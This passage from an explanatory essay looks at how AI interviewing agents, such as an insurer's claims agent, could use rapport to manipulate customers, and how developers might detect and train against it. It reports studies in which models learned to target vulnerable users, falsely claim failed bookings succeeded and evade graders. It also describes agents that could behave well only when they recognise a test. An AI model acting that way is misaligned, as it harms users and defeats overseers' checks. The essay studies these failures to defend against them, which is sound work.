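| False admissions (of 200) | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Diagnosticity | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Rapport, converted to a 5-point scale | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Extra warmth after answers that hurt the claim | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Understood that an admission could cost them the claim | 85% | 88% | 30% |
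| True admissions withdrawn | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Replies with one of the eight cues | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The third agent would get more admissions than the other warm agent, 200 compared with 140, but one in five would be false, compared with one in 14. An insurer that looked only at the number of admissions would therefore think the third agent was the best. The two warm agents would have nearly the same rapport scores and identical results on the eight cues. They would differ in false admissions, conditional warmth, and what people understood and later took back.

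The second agent would also help the insurer, obtaining 30 more true admissions than the plain agent and no more false ones, even though nearly everyone it spoke to understood the risk. Real results like these would be good evidence that rapport can help an honest interviewer. If the second agent also produced more false admissions than the plain one, the insurer would have to look for the fault in its questions, however well intended they were.

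Someone who ignored a leak may want to withdraw her admission because she would rather the insurer didn't know, though the insurer has a legitimate interest in knowing. The 20% who withdraw true admissions made to the honest agents would include people like this, so the complaint against the third agent would rest on the additional 30 percentage points.

### How a model could pass and still manipulate

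The invented third agent is clumsy, because it pushes people into false admissions and cools towards those who resist. A cleverer agent could ask only open questions and be equally warm whatever people said. It might obtain 160 true admissions and eight false ones, for a diagnosticity of 20, better than any agent in the table. It would resemble the reciprocal chatbot that got people to answer honestly while hiding its purpose, or the romance scammer who praised a victim's caution.

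Such an agent might also pass the questions about understanding. It could say early that a slow leak may affect the claim, then spend 15 minutes being sympathetic before it asked about the hose. People would remember the warning when the researchers asked about it, but they might not have been thinking of it when they answered the agent. The researchers could detect this by varying when the agent gives the warning and checking whether people make fewer admissions when it comes immediately before the question.

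The offer to withdraw could also fail, because some people would be embarrassed to change their story, and others might have grown fond of the agent and forgive it. Baier saw a similar weakness in her own test.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Suppose an agent treats most customers fairly but exploits the loneliest 5%, leading half of them to make false admissions, while the rate for everyone else stays at 5%. The overall rate would rise only to about 7%. Among 200 people without a warning sign, that is 14 or 15 false admissions instead of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. To detect this, researchers would have to recruit enough lonely or deferential people to analyse them separately, and take particular care not to harm them.

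An agent might behave well only because it recognized the test. A capable model might work out that the claims were not genuine, because a simulated flat with three disasters in half an hour is not very realistic. The insurer could check for this by comparing a sample of real claims with plumbers' reports, which would provide some independent evidence of what happened. This would help show whether the agent's admissions were true, but the insurer would still have to tell real customers what the agent had been doing and ask whether they minded.

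## Training a model to build rapport without exploiting it

A developer that can detect manipulation still has to train a model not to do it. AI companies usually begin by writing down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI a Model Spec. Both companies let businesses that build on their models decide much about how those models talk to customers.

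### What developers ask for in writing

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls these businesses operators. It says Claude should treat an operator's instructions much as a new employee treats a manager's, and follow even odd ones if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. An insurer could therefore tell Claude, without giving a reason, to be warm and win customers' confidence.

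Operators may only limit or adjust the help Claude gives. They may not use Claude against the users it is talking to, for instance by having it withhold information in ways that damage users' interests. Askell and colleagues also tell Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and never to "psychologically manipulate users against their own interests", for example by exploiting their emotions or creating false urgency.

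The rules on honesty are stricter than that phrase, which taken alone would leave room for manipulating people for their own good. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as pretending to love a disappointing gift, although it may keep its opinions to itself. The insurer's agent could sympathize with the woman whose kitchen flooded, but not claim to have had a flood itself. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing their interests. The dealer's agent could therefore decline to reveal its lowest price, but not bluff about it.

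Two passages resemble the disclosure test. One says that Claude should not deceive users in harmful ways or in ways "that they would object to". The other says that people may rely on Claude if they would endorse doing so on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should show that it cares about them having other sources of support. These rules have the same weakness as the disclosure test, since a very lonely person might endorse almost any amount of reliance.

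OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The first version included the default rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Taken literally, this rule would discourage an agent from correcting a customer who wrongly believes her policy covers slow leaks. In its summary of a later version, OpenAI instead asks models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to help people make their own best decisions. This guidance is closer to the working definition of manipulation, because it lets a model change someone's mind by telling her something true.

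OpenAI lets developers, its word for operators, override most of the Model Spec's guidelines within limits it sets. An instruction to win a customer's confidence mostly concerns style, so a developer could presumably give it. If an insurer's agent then used that confidence to find grounds for rejecting her claim, it would be steering her to serve the insurer's agenda. The rule against steering users with an agenda protects her only if it covers a developer's agenda and the developer can't override it. Anthropic addresses this case directly by forbidding operators to turn Claude against users.

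However, an insurer with bad intentions can leave them out of the agent's instructions. It could tell the agent only to be friendly and ask about everything, then have its staff search the transcripts for reasons to reject claims. As far as the agent could tell, it would be following the rules, but the customer would still be worse off. Good rules also don't guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to it.

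### Warmth that costs accuracy

Companies also train models to be warm, which can make them less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on the new replies, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o.

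The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 10 to 30 points.

The gap between warm and original models also depended on what the researchers added to the question.

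| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| The user admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| The user is sad | 11.9 |
| The user states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The user states a wrong belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop by the smallest model, so the training had not made them less capable in general. Their replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, the average rise in error rate was still 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. Instructing models to be warm, without training them,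 could also increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth. The models are also old, and companies with more elaborate training may avoid the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but tested neither idea.

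The models in the study answered questions, while an interviewer mostly asks them, so the results don't show that a warm interviewer collects less accurate accounts. But if the woman with the flooded kitchen writes that she is worn out and that she assumes her policy covers slow leaks, a model trained to be warm is more likely to agree with her. She would then mention the hose because of a false assurance, even though nobody at the insurer had decided to mislead her.

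### Training on approval

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the reward is users' approval. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

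In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Some approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and it learned to do so. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The susceptible users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model also learned to target them when the descriptions did not call them gullible, so it could learn to use other cues.

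In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that it had made the booking. Williams and colleagues then used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling, which was harder to detect. For instance, it asked whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather.

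Mixing in ordinary safety examples did not help much either, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The model sometimes scored better on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) without becoming much less harmful, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what such training can produce but not how often this happens in practice. Later research suggests that real people's approval is a poor guide too. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing view. Participants preferred the flattering models even when the advice was bad.

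### Why the reward favours manipulation

A model can learn to manipulate people even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the insurer's agent earns one point whenever a customer admits that she knew about a leak, whatever her reason for admitting it. In some practice conversations, the agent warns that a slow leak can affect the claim, and 50 in 100 customers admit they knew. In others, it says that old hoses drip in plenty of homes, and 65 in 100 do. Reassurance earns more points on average, so training makes the agent reassure people more often.

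Any reward based on agreement, approval or the amount of information collected can encourage manipulation. An agent rewarded for collecting information gains by hiding why it wants that information. One rewarded for agreement gains by asking leading questions, and one rewarded for approval gains by giving false reassurance. Manipulation that fails earns nothing extra, so training tends to keep the effective kinds. If guilt trips annoyed people, an agent would probably stop using them but keep using charm.

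### What police training can teach developers

Police forces have tried for decades to train officers to be both friendly and fair. In 1998 the Home Office commissioned Clarke and Milne to find out whether PEACE interviewing courses had worked. Milne, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *The cognitive interview*, write that officers were not using everything they had learned. Poorly prepared trainers had typically taught them for a week, and the officers got little supervision afterwards.

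*Interviewing suspects of crime* (Clarke, Milne and Bull, 2011) compared 174 real interviews from six police forces. Officers with PEACE training conducted longer interviews than those without it, but the study found no other statistically significant differences. Interviews were better in forces that had a policy of supervising them, particularly in the phases where the officer engages the suspect and explains what will happen. Those forces may also have been better run in other ways, so supervision may not explain the whole difference.

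Longer courses may do more, but researchers disagree about how much. Griffiths and Milne analysed 60 interviews that 15 officers conducted before and after a three-week advanced course. According to Milne and colleagues, the officers improved on everything measured, but complex skills such as building rapport declined once they were back at work and kept declining over 18 months. Gabbert, Scott and Brouillard, in *Enhancing investigative interview skills with brief educational videos*, write that officers in the same study got better at simple tasks, such as telling suspects their rights, but not at complex ones, such as asking appropriate questions.

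Gabbert and colleagues also cite *Assessing the efficacy of investigative interviewing training courses* (Akca, Dion-Larivière and Eastwood, 2021), a review of 30 courses in which questioning and rapport were the skills that most often failed to improve. Courses with several sessions had the most consistent effect. In Gabbert and colleagues' own experiment, 44 psychology students improved at both skills after watching two videos totalling 40 minutes. The students did their final interview soon afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last.

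The clearest evidence about supervision comes from interviews with children. *Is Ongoing Feedback Necessary to Maintain The Quality of Investigative Interviews* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2002) studied eight experienced American police officers who questioned children about alleged sexual abuse. For about a year, psychologists gave the officers written feedback on every interview and met them every four to eight weeks. The study then compared 37 of these interviews with 37 similar ones from the six months after the feedback ended.

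Once supervision ended, the officers soon asked fewer open questions and relied more on suggestive questions and ones that offered a choice of answers. The first of these came after about four questions or remarks by the officer, compared with eight under supervision. The children gave an average of 137 relevant details, down from 211. The officers had not had time to forget a year of coaching, so they probably still knew what to do, but nobody was checking any more that they did it.

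For a similar reason, asking trainees what they think is a poor test of a course. *Evaluating the Vermont State police's PEACE model training program* (Fallon, Snook and colleagues, 2022) surveyed officers after their training, and most agreed with the majority of the survey's statements about memory and coercion. Their answers don't show how they would treat a suspect, just as a model's correct answers about manipulation don't show how it would treat a customer.

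A model's skills don't fade over time as a police officer's do, but its behaviour can change when someone trains it further or gives it new instructions. An insurer could undo much of the developer's work by fine-tuning the model on chats that ended in cheap settlements. The effect would be much larger than that of one careless officer, because every customer would talk to a copy of the same model. But the developer could also correct every copy at once.

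The most useful lesson for developers is that the psychologists gave feedback on the questions the officers asked, not on how many allegations the children made. A developer could have experts grade an agent's questions and explanations without looking at what customers revealed, so that the agent isn't rewarded for getting more admissions. But graders can miss subtle manipulation, and a model may learn to produce whatever they miss, as the booking chatbot did.

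### Rewarding accuracy instead of quantity

The simplest method is to reward the agent for obtaining true information and penalize it for obtaining false information. This method and the three that follow are proposals for interviewing agents, not established techniques. It requires practice cases in which the developer knows what happened, such as the simulated floods and fires in the proposed evaluation. Similar training has helped human interviewers. Pompedda (2022) reports that people who practised on simulated children and received feedback asked better questions and more often correctly concluded whether abuse had occurred.

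The penalty for false information has to be large. Suppose an agent questions 100 guilty and 100 innocent people, who confess at the rates in Russano and colleagues' cheating experiment. If it earns one point for each true confession and loses *k* points for each false one, it scores 46 − 6*k* without minimization and 81 − 18*k* with it. Minimization therefore earns more unless *k* is above about 2.9. If 80% of the people are guilty, the penalty has to be almost 12 points, because the agent questions four guilty people for every innocent one.

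This method fails mainly because manipulation can produce true answers, so a reward for accuracy would score the reciprocal chatbot as an excellent interviewer.

### Subtracting what people take back

A developer could also stop rewarding the agent for anything people withdraw after learning its aim and methods. Suppose the insurer's agent has two practice conversations with the same customer. In conversation A, it explains that a slow leak can affect the claim. In conversation B, it doesn't mention this and tells her that nobody would blame her for an old hose.

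| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Details obtained | 9 | 14 |
| True details | 9 | 13 |
| False details | 0 | 1 |
| True details withdrawn after disclosure | 1 | 6 |
| Score: one point per detail | 9 | 14 |
| Score: one point per true detail, minus three per false one | 9 | 10 |
| Score: as above, but no points for withdrawn details | 8 | 4 |

Conversation B scores much higher than conversation A if the agent earns a point for every detail. It still scores slightly higher if the score also reflects accuracy, because its extra true details outweigh the false one. Conversation A scores higher only if the score also excludes withdrawn details, so training on that score would favour the explanation over the reassurance.

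Someone other than the agent should tell people about the agent's aim and methods. Otherwise the agent could learn to describe these so reassuringly that nobody withdraws anything.

The agent might also learn to avoid awkward questions, since people are most likely to withdraw facts that hurt their claim. If it did, the insurer could no longer detect dishonest claims. One remedy is to measure how much people withdraw after talking to a plain, honest agent, and penalize only withdrawals above that level.

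### Examples that differ in one fact

The same friendly words can be fair or manipulative depending on what the insurer wants, so an agent can't learn the difference from the words alone. Developers could train it on pairs of examples that differ in only one fact. In one such pair, the customer's message would be the same, but the insurer would instruct the agent to get a complete account in the first example and to find grounds for rejecting the claim in the second. The agent should ask its questions in the first case. In the second, it should refuse to pursue the hidden aim and make sure the customer knows how her answers could be used.

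Another pair could contain two equally kind replies to a customer who asks whether the leak matters. One would tell her truthfully that it might affect her cover, and the other would tell her that it won't. Training the model to prefer the truthful reply would teach it to avoid false claims about consequences without teaching it to avoid kindness. This is similar to the "warm but honest" examples that Ibrahim and colleagues suggest.

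The main weakness is that real instructions are rarely so explicit. A model might learn to refuse when an insurer openly asks for grounds to reject claims, but not when the insurer asks it to "explore the history of the damage" for the same purpose. Varying the wording of the examples would help, but no number of them would let an agent recognize an aim that appears nowhere in its instructions.

### Keeping warmth independent of the answer

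An agent shouldn't be kinder when a customer says something that saves the agent's owner money. To discourage this, a developer could measure the difference in warmth as in the proposed evaluation and subtract reward in proportion to it. If the developer subtracted four points of reward for each point of difference, then in that evaluation's invented results the agent whose goal was to reject claims would lose ten points and the honest warm agent would lose less than one.

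Some differences are reasonable, since a customer who tearfully admits a mistake needs more comfort than one who calmly denies making one. The developer should therefore compare replies to messages that express the same emotion but have opposite effects on the claim.

The easiest way for an agent to avoid the penalty is to be cold to everybody. This might do little harm to accuracy, since the cold models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were about as accurate as the originals or better. But a friendly manner helped witnesses remember more of the bar fight, and someone standing in a flooded kitchen would benefit from kindness. A minimum warmth score would keep the agent from becoming cold, but the agent could still be equally charming to everyone while hiding its aim, so the developer would need to combine this penalty with at least one of the other methods.

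### An agent that discloses only when tested

Any of these methods could produce an agent that behaves well only in conversations that resemble its training. It might explain the consequences of a slow leak to a customer who seems like a test participant, but leave them out for one who seems real. The therapist chatbot was similarly selective, treating most users properly but harming the few who rewarded it for harmful behavior.

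Developers can more easily detect an agent that has merely learned to satisfy its training rewards if they keep some measurements out of training. For example, they could train an agent with paired examples and the warmth penalty, and use withdrawals only as a test, which an agent with this problem would be more likely to fail. If they used every measurement as a reward, they would have no independent way to check the result.

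The insurer also has to keep checking after the agent starts work, as the psychologists did with the police officers. It could regularly pick customers at random, have a person explain what the agent was trying to find out and why, and let them correct or withdraw their answers before it decides their claims. Because the conversations would be real, the agent couldn't recognize them as tests.

The most important disclosure could come from ordinary software instead of depending on training. The software could display a fixed notice about slow leaks immediately before any question about the hose, whatever the agent had already written. The agent could not omit the notice, though it could still try to play it down.
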